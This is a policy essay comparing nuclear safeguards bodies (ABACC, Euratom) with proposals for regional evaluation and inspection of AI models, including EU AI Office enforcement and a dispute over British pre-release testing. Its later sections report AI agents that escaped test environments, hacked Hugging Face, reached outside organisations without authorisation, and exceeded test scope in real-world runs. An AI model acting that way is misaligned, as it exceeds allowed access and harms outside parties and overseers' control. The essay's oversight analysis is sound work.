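ABACC's governing commission has four members, two from Argentina and two from Brazil. In 2022 each country sent one official from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authorities, so diplomats and technical people shared the decisions. Neither country can outvote the other, which protects both from unfair findings, but either country's two members could also block a finding that is fair.

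The same pairing continues below the commission. One Argentine and one Brazilian head the secretariat, which runs the agency day to day. Under them, one officer from each country shares responsibility for each main area of work: equipment, accounting, inspections, and planning and evaluation. An Argentine who wanted to hide a problem at an Argentine plant would have to hide it from a Brazilian colleague with the same files.

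Argentine experts inspect Brazilian plants, and vice versa. Most of them have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear sector and answer to the ABACC secretariat only while on a mission. Fernández told Dunlap that their experience gives ABACC an advantage over the IAEA, whose inspectors may not know a given type of plant in detail. Someone who works in a fuel plant all year has a good idea of where material could go missing.

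In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections and 70 visits to check plant designs, and its work under the common system took 889 inspector-days. Inspectors made 650 non-destructive measurements, did 177 weighing tests, and took 34 samples for analysis. Because the agency cannot afford its own laboratories, it uses existing ones in the two countries, and a sample from Brazil may go to Argentina.

The two governments pay equal shares of the budget, about $5 million a year, although Dunlap counts 51 nuclear sites in Argentina and only 26 in Brazil. Brazil therefore pays half the cost of a system with two-thirds of its sites in Argentina, which may be a fair price for knowing what its neighbour is doing. A formula based on the number of sites would have started an argument about money with each new plant and given the larger payer a claim to more votes.

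### What Brazil hid at Resende

Inspectors who know the industry well are also the people best able to copy what they see. One of the Brazilians who helped set up ABACC compared it to cotton wool placed between two crystals to keep them from damaging each other. He was referring to contact between Brazil's nuclear programme and the IAEA, which Brazil worried could lead to industrial espionage. Even with ABACC in place, Brazil ended up in a public quarrel over this issue.

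Brazil was building a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant would use centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that its heavier and lighter atoms partly separate. Brazil's navy had designed the centrifuges, which Brazil said were up to 30% more efficient than earlier equipment. It also said competitors could steal the design by looking at it. Squassoni and Fite attribute the claimed efficiency gain to the use of two magnetic bearings, where other designs had one. They add that Brazil reportedly feared it would have only two hours to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in.

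In the spring of 2004, IAEA inspectors visiting a Brazilian uranium enrichment plant found much of the equipment hidden. The Arms Control Association, a policy group in Washington, reported at the time that Brazil offered to let the inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant and take samples in the surrounding area. The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges, to be sure that nobody was diverting material.

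Measuring what goes in and out can establish a good deal. Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235, and splits it into fuel at 4% and waste at 0.3%. The amount of fuel is

P = F × (x_F − x_W) / (x_P − x_W)

where F is the uranium fed in and the three x's are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed (F), the product (P) and the waste (W). That gives 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) / (4 − 0.3), or about 111 kg of fuel and 889 kg of waste. The 7.11 kg of uranium-235 that went in must also come out, 4.44 kg in the fuel and 2.67 kg in the waste. If somebody drew off 10 kg of the fuel through a hidden pipe, inspectors measuring the rest would find both totals short.

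The balance would not detect undeclared uranium that an operator brought in, enriched and removed through unmonitored pipes, because the declared amounts would still add up. Inspectors therefore have good reason to examine the pipework, even if they never see the centrifuge bearings.

The settlement followed roughly that line. In October Brazil offered to show the pipes and valves while keeping other components behind panels, and inspectors visited the next day. They returned in November, and on the 25th IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle. He said it would allow credible inspections while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite describe the apparent terms. Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module but had to redesign the casings for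 later modules, presumably so that inspectors could see the machines without learning the secret. The IAEA would add seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium gas enters and leaves the groups of centrifuges.

Brazil kept its secret but drew suspicion. The IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out, so Brazil was asking for an exception. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. There were also rumours that the panels hid a foreign design that Brazil had acquired covertly. A host that wants to cover part of its equipment would do better to agree on the covers before the first inspection, because covers requested later look like an attempt to evade the rules.

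### Would neighbours cover for each other?

Two governments that inspect only each other could agree to overlook each other's breaches. In the 1980s, some observers in the United States and Western Europe even feared that Argentina and Brazil would build a nuclear bomb together.

The history partly supports the objection. Argentina knew about the test shafts at Cachimbo while Brazil's government was still denying them, and chose not to let them derail the talks. Spektor calls this "strategic patience". It probably helped bring Brazil into negotiations, and Argentina had no duty then to report what it knew. But an inspector who showed the same patience today would be concealing a violation. The two countries had also backed each other's refusal to join the NPT for years, so each had experience protecting the other from outside criticism.

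Argentina also has a reason not to collude, because it would be among the first to suffer from a secret Brazilian weapon. Argentine officials seem to have kept that in mind. According to a leaked American cable from 2009, they discussed what Argentina would do in the unlikely event that Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapons capacity. Some Argentines have opposed the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access, because they thought it would make ABACC redundant and end Argentina's only means of seeing into Brazil's programme. People who value inspection that much are unlikely to be ignoring violations. Still, a long run of clean reports cannot show whether inspectors are colluding, because inspectors who had agreed to ignore violations would write the same reports as honest inspectors in states that had committed none.

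The better reply is that there is a third inspector, the IAEA. As an invented example, suppose that ABACC, when it does its job honestly, would detect a particular breach 80% of the time, and that the IAEA, working separately, would detect it 50% of the time. Both would miss it 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of the time, so together they would detect it 90% of the time. If the neighbours colluded, the chance of detection would fall to 50%. This depends on the IAEA working separately. If it took all its readings from ABACC's instruments, the neighbours could deceive it as well.

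Marzo recalled that IAEA inspectors at first doubted whether ABACC could do technical verification at all, and that persuading them took three years. A new AI body should expect established evaluators to be just as slow to trust it. Collusion would also be harder to guard against, because no global verifier exists to act as the third inspector. The nearest substitute is an observer from a government institute outside the region who has the right to choose some of the tests, keep a copy of the results and publish a dissent.

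### Conditions for copying the model

ABACC remains the only bilateral nuclear inspectorate in the world. In Rio de Janeiro in 2014, Dunlap asked Fernández and her Brazilian counterpart, Orpet Peixoto, whether the model could work elsewhere. They named three conditions that had made the agency possible: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence between the two countries, and willingness on both sides to submit to strict inspection.

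Fernández doubted that the model would take hold elsewhere, because trust between the two countries' technicians grew out of a history no other region shares. Peixoto thought parts of it could work even in the Middle East, but he saw difficulties wherever neighbours trusted each other less or only some of them had nuclear weapons. He also stressed that technical groups had spent years making the two accounting systems compatible before the presidents could decide to create an agency.

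Dunlap himself is more pessimistic about the Middle East and Korea. In each, one state has nuclear weapons and its rival does not, so the two have nothing equivalent to open to inspection. North Korea has also shown no interest in such an arrangement, although South Korea has had a technical cooperation agreement with ABACC since 2006. He suggests that India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, might be better candidates if they were ever willing to accept scheduled inspections. Most participants in Doyle's workshop were also sceptical, because they thought Iran, Iraq and North Korea had much stronger motives to build weapons than Argentina or Brazil ever had.

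Willingness to be inspected is probably the rarest of the three conditions, because governments find it much easier to promise restraint than to let a neighbour check. Dunlap counts 114 countries in treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of their regions, but only two in ABACC, whose members inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

### Crossed evaluation of AI models

Two states that wanted to check each other's AI developers could copy much of this arrangement. Each would send evaluators to test the other's models and report the results to a small joint secretariat, staffed by paired officers and funded equally by both states. If a visiting team found that a model gave detailed help with a cyberattack, the secretariat would ask the host state for an explanation before either government made an accusation.

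Choosing evaluators is more awkward than in the nuclear case because the people who understand a language model best often work for its developer's competitors, and what they learn in a week could be worth a great deal to their employers. Governments could draw most of the team from public institutes and universities and bring in company engineers only for narrow tasks that do not expose them to a competitor's methods.

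Before any visit, the two sides need to agree on a list of tests, which would serve the same purpose as the common accounting system. For each test, the list would specify the ability being tested, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, how answers are scored, and what result counts as an anomaly. The visiting team should keep the exact questions to itself, because a developer that had them in advance could train the model to pass, much as a plant operator who knew which containers inspectors would check could make sure those were full.

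The test itself could take place in a secure room at the host's site. Both sides have something to protect. The host does not want to lose the model's parameters, often called weights, and the visitors do not want to hand over their questions, some of which may describe dangerous procedures. A workable sequence would be:

1. Both teams inspect a computer that has no connection to the outside, and agree on the software it will run.
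2. The host loads the model. A program calculates its hash, the short code that identifies the file, and both teams write it down.
3. The visitors load their questions, the model answers them, and the software scores the answers. Where a person has to judge an answer, one evaluator from each side reads it in the room.
4. The computer prints a sheet with the agreed scores, and both teams sign it.
5. Both teams watch as the storage is wiped or destroyed, so that neither the weights nor the questions leave.

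The sheet of scores is too small to hold a copy of a model. If it lists 200 tests, each with a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, it can hold at most about 1,330 bits (200 × log₂(101)), or 170 bytes. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a trillion bytes. A rigged scoring program could still hide something as short as a password in the scores, so both teams have to check the software. The evaluators will also remember some of what they read, so the visitors should retire their most sensitive questions after using them.

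This arrangement resembles the settlement at Resende, since the weights stay hidden while the evaluators observe inputs and outputs, but it tells the evaluators less. At Resende the feed had to match the fuel and waste, so measuring them could reveal missing material. A model that answers 2,000 questions safely may still answer the next one dangerously. The host could also present a safer model for testing than the one it offers to customers. The hash helps with that, but only if the evaluators can later run the same program on the model in service, at the data centre where it operates.

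### Starting with an open-weight model

The first joint exercise should use an open-weight model from a third country. Each team can download the same file, confirm the hash, run the agreed list on its own computers and compare scores. Neither side has to risk a secret or defend a national company. Any large difference in scores must come from chance or the teams' methods, because the model is identical. The teams can then swap places and repeat the tests on each other's equipment, which would be an inexpensive rehearsal for the secure room. Like the visits of the late 1980s, the exercise would verify little, but it would show whether each side keeps appointments and shares logs.

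A third party could make the test more demanding by retraining a copy of the model to have ten hidden faults and asking both teams to find them. A team with an independent 70% chance of finding each fault would find seven on average, and all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The test measures skill but not honesty, because a team that plans to cover up faults in its neighbour's model later has no reason to hide the ones it finds in a practice model.

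### Which states have something to exchange

Argentina and Brazil each had an enrichment plant that the other wanted to see. Few pairs of states each have something in AI that the other wants to see. Argentina and Brazil do not, because neither has a developer close to the most advanced models.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which compete in developing language models and hosting data centres, are probably the closest match to Brazil and Argentina. Some of their models are already open-weight, so the access worth trading would be to unreleased versions, training runs and data centres. Their governments could order state-backed developers to cooperate, as Brazil's government could order its navy to. American companies that rent space in those data centres would be harder to include.

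Japan and South Korea could probably start sooner. Both belong to the International Network, have government institutes and have companies that train their own models. Neither has much reason to fear the other's models, so they lack that motive for inspections, but they might still set them up to save their companies from being tested twice.

The United States and China have the most to show each other and the strongest reasons for suspicion. They could exchange evaluators even though they are not in the same region. The exchange would be uneven as long as several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights while the leading American companies keep theirs secret. American evaluators can already test the published Chinese models without permission, so China would have to offer something else, such as access to unreleased models or training records. The two governments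 also trust each other far less than Argentina and Brazil did in 1985. For now, they could attempt little more than an exercise on an open-weight model.

In Southeast Asia, Singapore has experienced evaluators, and Malaysia has data centres. That is a basis for a contract or a shared laboratory, but a poor one for mutual inspection, because Malaysia would open its sites to Singapore without getting comparable ones to inspect in return.

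## Giving the body legal powers

Argentine inspectors can enter a Brazilian plant because Brazil promised by treaty to admit them. If Brazil broke that promise, Argentina could protest or leave the treaty, but it could not force Brazil to admit its inspectors. Euratom's inspectors have more power because they can get a court order to enter.

### Euratom's hold over operators

Euratom's founders placed duties on companies as well as governments. Under Article 78 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics to the European Commission. Under Article 79, operators must keep records that let the Commission account for their material. A plant manager in Spain must therefore provide these documents directly to the Commission,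 and only has to tell the Spanish authorities what the plant has sent.

The Commission recruits its own inspectors. It must consult a state before an inspector's first visit there, but not before later ones. Inspectors who show their credentials have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to check the material. The state may send officials with them, as long as this does not slow the inspectors down.

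If somebody opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The state's authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. The Commission has no police, so this procedure depends on a national government obeying a court.

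Article 83 lists four sanctions against companies, in order of severity:

1. a warning
2. loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance
3. up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the state choose together
4. loss of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The list does not include fines, but the fourth sanction could cost a fuel plant more than most fines would, because the plant cannot operate without uranium. The Commission can also order a member state to end an infringement by a deadline, and can take the state straight to the Court if it misses that deadline.

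### The uranium that left Lingen by mistake

In May 1990 a fuel plant in Lingen, West Germany, unknowingly sent three boxes holding about 147 kg of enriched uranium to the United States. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how workers at the plant, which belonged to Advanced Nuclear Fuels, took one box off a pallet, left the pallet outside near some empty containers, and forgot about the other three boxes. Three days later another employee saw the radioactivity labels, assumed the containers were empty, and relabelled them. The boxes went by lorry to Luxembourg and by air to Seattle. The plant learned that the uranium was missing only after its American parent company found it in a routine radiation check.

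The plant told the Commission the next day. The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert anything, but it considered the negligence too serious for a warning. It put the company under administration for four months. The administrators dealt only with safeguards, but on that subject they could see every document and give any instruction to managers and staff.

The shipment was small by the usual measure. Companies normally had to announce an export in advance only if it exceeded one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to uranium that is closer to weapons use. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is

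effective kilograms = weight in kg × enrichment²

One Lingen box held 49.84 kg enriched to 2.7%, and the other two together held 97.15 kg enriched to 3.95%. The total was at most 49.84 × 0.027² + 97.15 × 0.0395², or about 0.19 effective kilograms. The company's failure to give advance notice was a violation only because the Commission had set a stricter rule for that plant in 1985. An AI body would need a similar power to set terms for individual developers, since general thresholds will miss some cases that matter.

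The appeal revealed a weakness in the treaty. Appealing against a Euratom sanction automatically suspends it, unless the Court orders otherwise. According to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), the administrators' term ran from 21 August to 21 December. The company appealed on 6 October, and the Court ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, so the appeal suspended the sanction for 62 of its 122 days. This did little harm because the company did not object to the administrators staying, but a hostile company could have shut them out for half their term by appealing.

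At least two later sanctions were only warnings. One, in 1992, concerned a facility at Dounreay in Scotland, as a minister confirmed in the UK Parliament's *Euratom Treaty*. The other, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021), gave Portugal's national nuclear research centre three months to report on how it had corrected late declarations and unreliable accounts. These cases show that the powers work on careless organisations, but they show little about how the powers would work against a determined operator backed by its government.

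### Planning for inspection at the design stage

The European Commission replaced its detailed rules for operators in 2025, explaining that the 2005 version had gradually become less effective as technology changed (European Commission, 2025). The new *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025) took effect on 6 July. It reduces paperwork for people who hold small amounts of material, has operators report electronically, and adds forms for sites such as underground waste repositories.

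The change that matters most for AI is the duty to plan for inspection early. The regulation covers an installation "from the planning stage", and anyone planning to build one counts as an operator. For reactors, fuel plants and other large sites, the operator proceeds as follows:

1. It sends a preliminary declaration as soon as it has defined the main design options.
2. It supplies details such as the owner, location, purpose and capacity as they become available, starting no later than its first application for a construction licence.
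3. It submits the complete declaration at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives.
4. It declares any later change to the purpose, type or layout at least 20 days before the work begins.

Inspectors have six months to send their first observations on a declaration. An architect can add space for a camera to a drawing at almost no cost, but cutting a hole in a finished concrete wall is expensive and may be impossible once the area is radioactive.

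For an AI developer, the equivalent of a building plan is the plan for a large training run. The developer would declare the run once it had decided how much computing power to use, and where and when to use it. Evaluators could then ask for things that are hard to add later, such as a reliable log of the computing used, a secure room for tests, and time for testing before the company's own staff start to rely on the model. They could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at agreed points during training. If a checkpoint isn't saved, the developer has to repeat the training to recover it. Checkpoints take up little storage, since ten copies of a trillion-parameter model would fit on one large hard drive.

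A notice period of 200 days would be too long, because a training run may last only a few months. Thirty days might be enough for evaluators to agree on checkpoints and logs. Developers would also have to declare major changes after the main run, such as retraining. Companies will reasonably object that early notice reveals their plans to competitors. The best answer is to limit the duty to the largest runs and punish evaluators who leak.

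### Three grades of authority

Euratom applies binding law. ABACC works under a treaty between two governments, and ASEAN's AI Safety Network rests on a voluntary declaration.

| Body | Who can order an inspection | Who receives the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | The Commission, with a court order if anybody resists | The Commission, which may pass data to the IAEA | The Commission against companies, and the Court against governments |
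| ABACC | Its secretariat | Its commission, then both governments | The inspected state, which must correct the fault; the other state can suspend or end the treaty |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Nobody | Whoever takes part | Each government, under its own law |

If the Lingen plant had been in Argentina, ABACC could have reported the missing boxes to its commission, but only Argentina's own authorities could have disciplined the company. Brazil's strongest response would have been to suspend the treaty, which is far too drastic when a company has forgotten a pallet. Euratom's scale of sanctions is useful because it includes penalties small enough for lapses like this.

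In Southeast Asia, a test can go ahead only if the developer agrees or a national law requires it. A declaration is useful because governments can sign one in a year and start working together, but it gives evaluators no legal basis for testing when a developer refuses.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the only regional body with legal powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against their developers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The EU can therefore make demands of a San Francisco company that wants European customers.

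Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Commission go further in steps. It can first request documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself. To do this, it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Finally, it can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A Commission spokesman said in September that recall was for extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

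The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Some may come from the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of outside specialists who can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The office will probably need them, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office does have some practice, as one of three members of the International Network that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) in a joint exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

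The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion, while one with €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission can impose a fine for withholding information or model access, even if it finds nothing wrong with the model. It can also keep the model off the European market. But the Act has no counterpart to Euratom's three-day court order for entry, so the Commission cannot send evaluators into the developer's building to run the tests.

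The AI Office's enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers began. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

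Two incidents then put the law under strain. During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was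 still assessing the replies, and it had not fined either company.

Any case would depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. The Act exempts research, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans suggest another reading, in which the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. The lawyers' doubts are serious, because the Act's main duties concern models that companies offer in the EU. Euratom avoids the problem by covering an installation before it is built. A new regional body should likewise define covered models to include those being tested or used internally, since these incidents caused harm before any customer was involved.

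Critics also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing use and test results. Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, have always checked what operators declare.

Cases may take years. Draft rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That is long compared with the life of an AI model, so the power to restrict a model quickly is likely to matter more than the power to fine.

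### Powers for governments that will not cede any

Few regions will copy the EU, whose members shared courts and binding laws for decades before they regulated AI. Governments that want to keep their authority can still use their existing powers to give a regional evaluator some legal force.

The simplest way to give the body legal powers is through public procurement. Every member puts the same clause in its contracts, requiring the supplier to let the regional body test the product. Suppose a developer makes a 30% profit on sales to governments, and giving evaluators access costs it $2 million a year. A government that spends $3 million a year on the model brings in only $0.9 million of profit, so the developer may prefer to lose the customer. Ten such governments with the same clause bring in $9 million of profit, so the developer has good reason to agree.

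Licensing can cover private users that procurement does not. A banking or health regulator could bar the firms it licenses from using an AI system for sensitive decisions without a recent report on the system from the regional body. The regulator would still decide what result is good enough. Similarly, a state that hosts data centres could require operators to show evaluators the records of large training runs as a condition of their permits. Neither method covers private individuals who download an open-weight model.

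Governments could also let the regional body work under their national regulators' powers. A national law would designate the body to run tests for the regulator. The regulator would sign each order for testing, the regional evaluators would do the work, and the regulator would act on the result, so no foreign official would give orders to a local company. But a government could protect a national champion by refusing to sign. The founding agreement should therefore give the regulator ten days to sign or publish its reasons for refusing.

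### Minimum clauses for a founding agreement

The following draft relies on borrowed powers and keeps decisions about products with each government. The periods and majorities are starting points for negotiation.

1. The Body tests AI models and systems that companies develop, host or sell in member states. It reports measurements and does not approve or ban products.
2. Within 18 months, each member will pass a law obliging these companies to keep test records, answer the Body's questions and give its evaluators access. Foreign companies must name a local representative who answers for these duties. A member without such a law will not see unpublished results.
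3. Developers will notify the Body at least 30 days before a large training run or major retraining begins. Their duties cover models in internal testing and use.
4. The director chooses what to test. Members may propose tests but may not veto them. The national regulator will sign the order within ten days or publish its reasons for refusing.
5. If a company resists an order, a national court will rule within three working days. Members' public bodies will buy no more of the product until the company complies.
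6. The Body will send each result to all members and to the company on the same day. The company has 14 days to comment. The Body will publish the result within 30 days, without details that would help an attacker.
7. Each member decides how to act on a result, and will tell the others within 60 days what it has done.
8. The Body will protect trade secrets and use what it learns only for evaluation. Members will make leaks a criminal offence.
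9. A member may exclude systems that it uses only for defence. Civilian uses of the same model remain covered.
10. An appeal does not stop a test. It may delay publication by no more than 30 days.
11. Members may change the technical annexes by a two-thirds majority. Changes to these clauses need the consent of all members.
12. A member may leave after giving 12 months' notice. The Body will finish and publish any test that the director chose before the member's last day. The member will pay its share until then, and its duty of secrecy continues.

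The duty to name a local representative has a precedent in nuclear safeguards. When a company from outside the EU controls a nuclear site, the European Commission holds the site's local management responsible for meeting the safeguards rules. An AI developer may have no staff in the region, so the law must require it to appoint a representative there.

A defence exemption will be harder to apply to AI models than to nuclear material. Euratom safeguards exclude material that a state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment, and inspectors can usually identify it. But a ministry of defence and a hospital may use copies of the same AI model, and if governments could exempt whole models, the evaluation body would soon have little left to test. Clause 9 therefore exempts specific defence uses of a model rather than the whole model.

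Clause 11 lets members update the tests quickly. The Commission proposed its new nuclear rules in December 2023 and adopted them in May 2025, and operators will not have to use some of the new reporting forms until October 2028. That timetable works for nuclear plants because they change slowly, but a list of AI tests would be out of date before it came into force.

The notice period for withdrawal should be long enough that no government can leave to escape a bad report. The NPT requires only three months' notice, and a developer could easily delay a test for that long. With 12 months' notice, and a duty to finish the tests already chosen, a government would gain little by leaving in a hurry. A departing state also needs the time to set up its own arrangements, as Britain had to when it left Euratom.

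## Getting access to models built elsewhere

A regional body has to negotiate for access to models built in the United States or China, where its members' laws have little force. It should first decide how much access it needs to answer its questions, because deeper access exposes the developer to more risk.

### Four levels of access

The public interface is the chat window or programming connection that customers use. Evaluators can use it to see how a product responds to ordinary users, which is enough for much deployment testing, such as checking a welfare chatbot's answers in Khmer. The developer risks little except embarrassment, since any customer could run the same test. But if the chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, evaluators cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models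 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on customers' use may leave evaluators with too few answers for a reliable result.

Evaluators can answer that question through an interface with the safeguards removed. The developer switches off the filters, or supplies a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse. Evaluators learn what somebody could do with the model after stealing it or getting round its safeguards. They can also measure how well the safeguards work by testing both versions. If the model without safeguards completes 40% of a set of dangerous tasks and the version with them completes 2%, the safeguards prevent 95% of the successes. American government testers already get versions with reduced safeguards under agreements with five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to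 AI models*.

A developer that lends out such a version trusts the evaluators with a dangerous tool. A malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one can cause harm by accident. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off, and it had internet access, which AISI then allowed by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

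Early access lets evaluators report while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Repeating tests matters when a fault appears only sometimes. If a model misbehaves at the rate Mythos 5 did, an evaluator with time for only five runs has about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

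Testing a model before release can delay the developer's launch and leak information about the product. The developer may also keep changing the model during the test, so that the results describe a version nobody will use. Each outsider with an account gives intruders another way in. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company began its limited release.

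The deepest level of access covers the model's internals and training records. Even partial access to the internals can save a lot of testing. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and an evaluator who sees these probabilities can multiply those for each piece of an answer to get the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can calculate the rate in a single pass, provided they know which answer to look for.

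With full access, evaluators can also observe activity inside the model or retrain a copy to bring out abilities that questioning misses. Training records help them judge what dangerous material the model learned from and whether the developer's own tests agree with theirs. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but such an assurance is much weaker evidence than the results themselves.

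Here the developer risks exposing its design. The probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and full access might let someone reconstruct some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers and letting evaluators work on site or through a restricted interface. That seems right for the parameters, but the April breach shows that restricted access still depends on who holds the passwords. Developers have so far been cautious, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access to internals and training data as highly limited.

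### The dispute over British access

AISI had long enjoyed better access than most foreign institutes. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The US government then took more control over who could use such models. An executive order in early June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before any "trusted partner" gets them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the threshold for inclusion is classified. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British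 defence institute RUSI, reports that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. The restriction was temporary. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use new models, although a White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases.

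Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, limited it to American organisations, and promised to work with the US government on expanding access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar American organisations. It was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

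On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. The senior administration official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

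It is less clear what the companies did. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 and declined to comment on the request. OpenAI also declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it withheld anything. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test these models, but it relied on Politico and had no confirmation from either company.

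The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. Butcher writes that the White House's order caused Anthropic to restrict that model. He may be right, but news of the restriction came out 15 days before news of the White House's request, and public accounts do not give the date of the request.

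The White House apparently only asked, and Anthropic appears to have agreed. After the June order, any American developer had reason to think that if it refused a request, the White House might order it to comply. AISI had a strong laboratory, a good record and a minister who could lobby Washington, yet it lost access to at least one important model. A new regional body would have fewer advantages. Any outside evaluator therefore needs the consent of the host state, the state whose law governs the developer. Even a legal right such as the EU AI Office's power to demand access might not be enough, because an American order could forbid the developer from handing over what a European order requires.

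The dispute seems to have been about who would test first, and the White House never announced that it wanted to exclude Britain permanently. A regional body that mainly tests systems already in use could tolerate a month's delay. The delay does more harm to an institute like AISI, which tries to find dangers before release.

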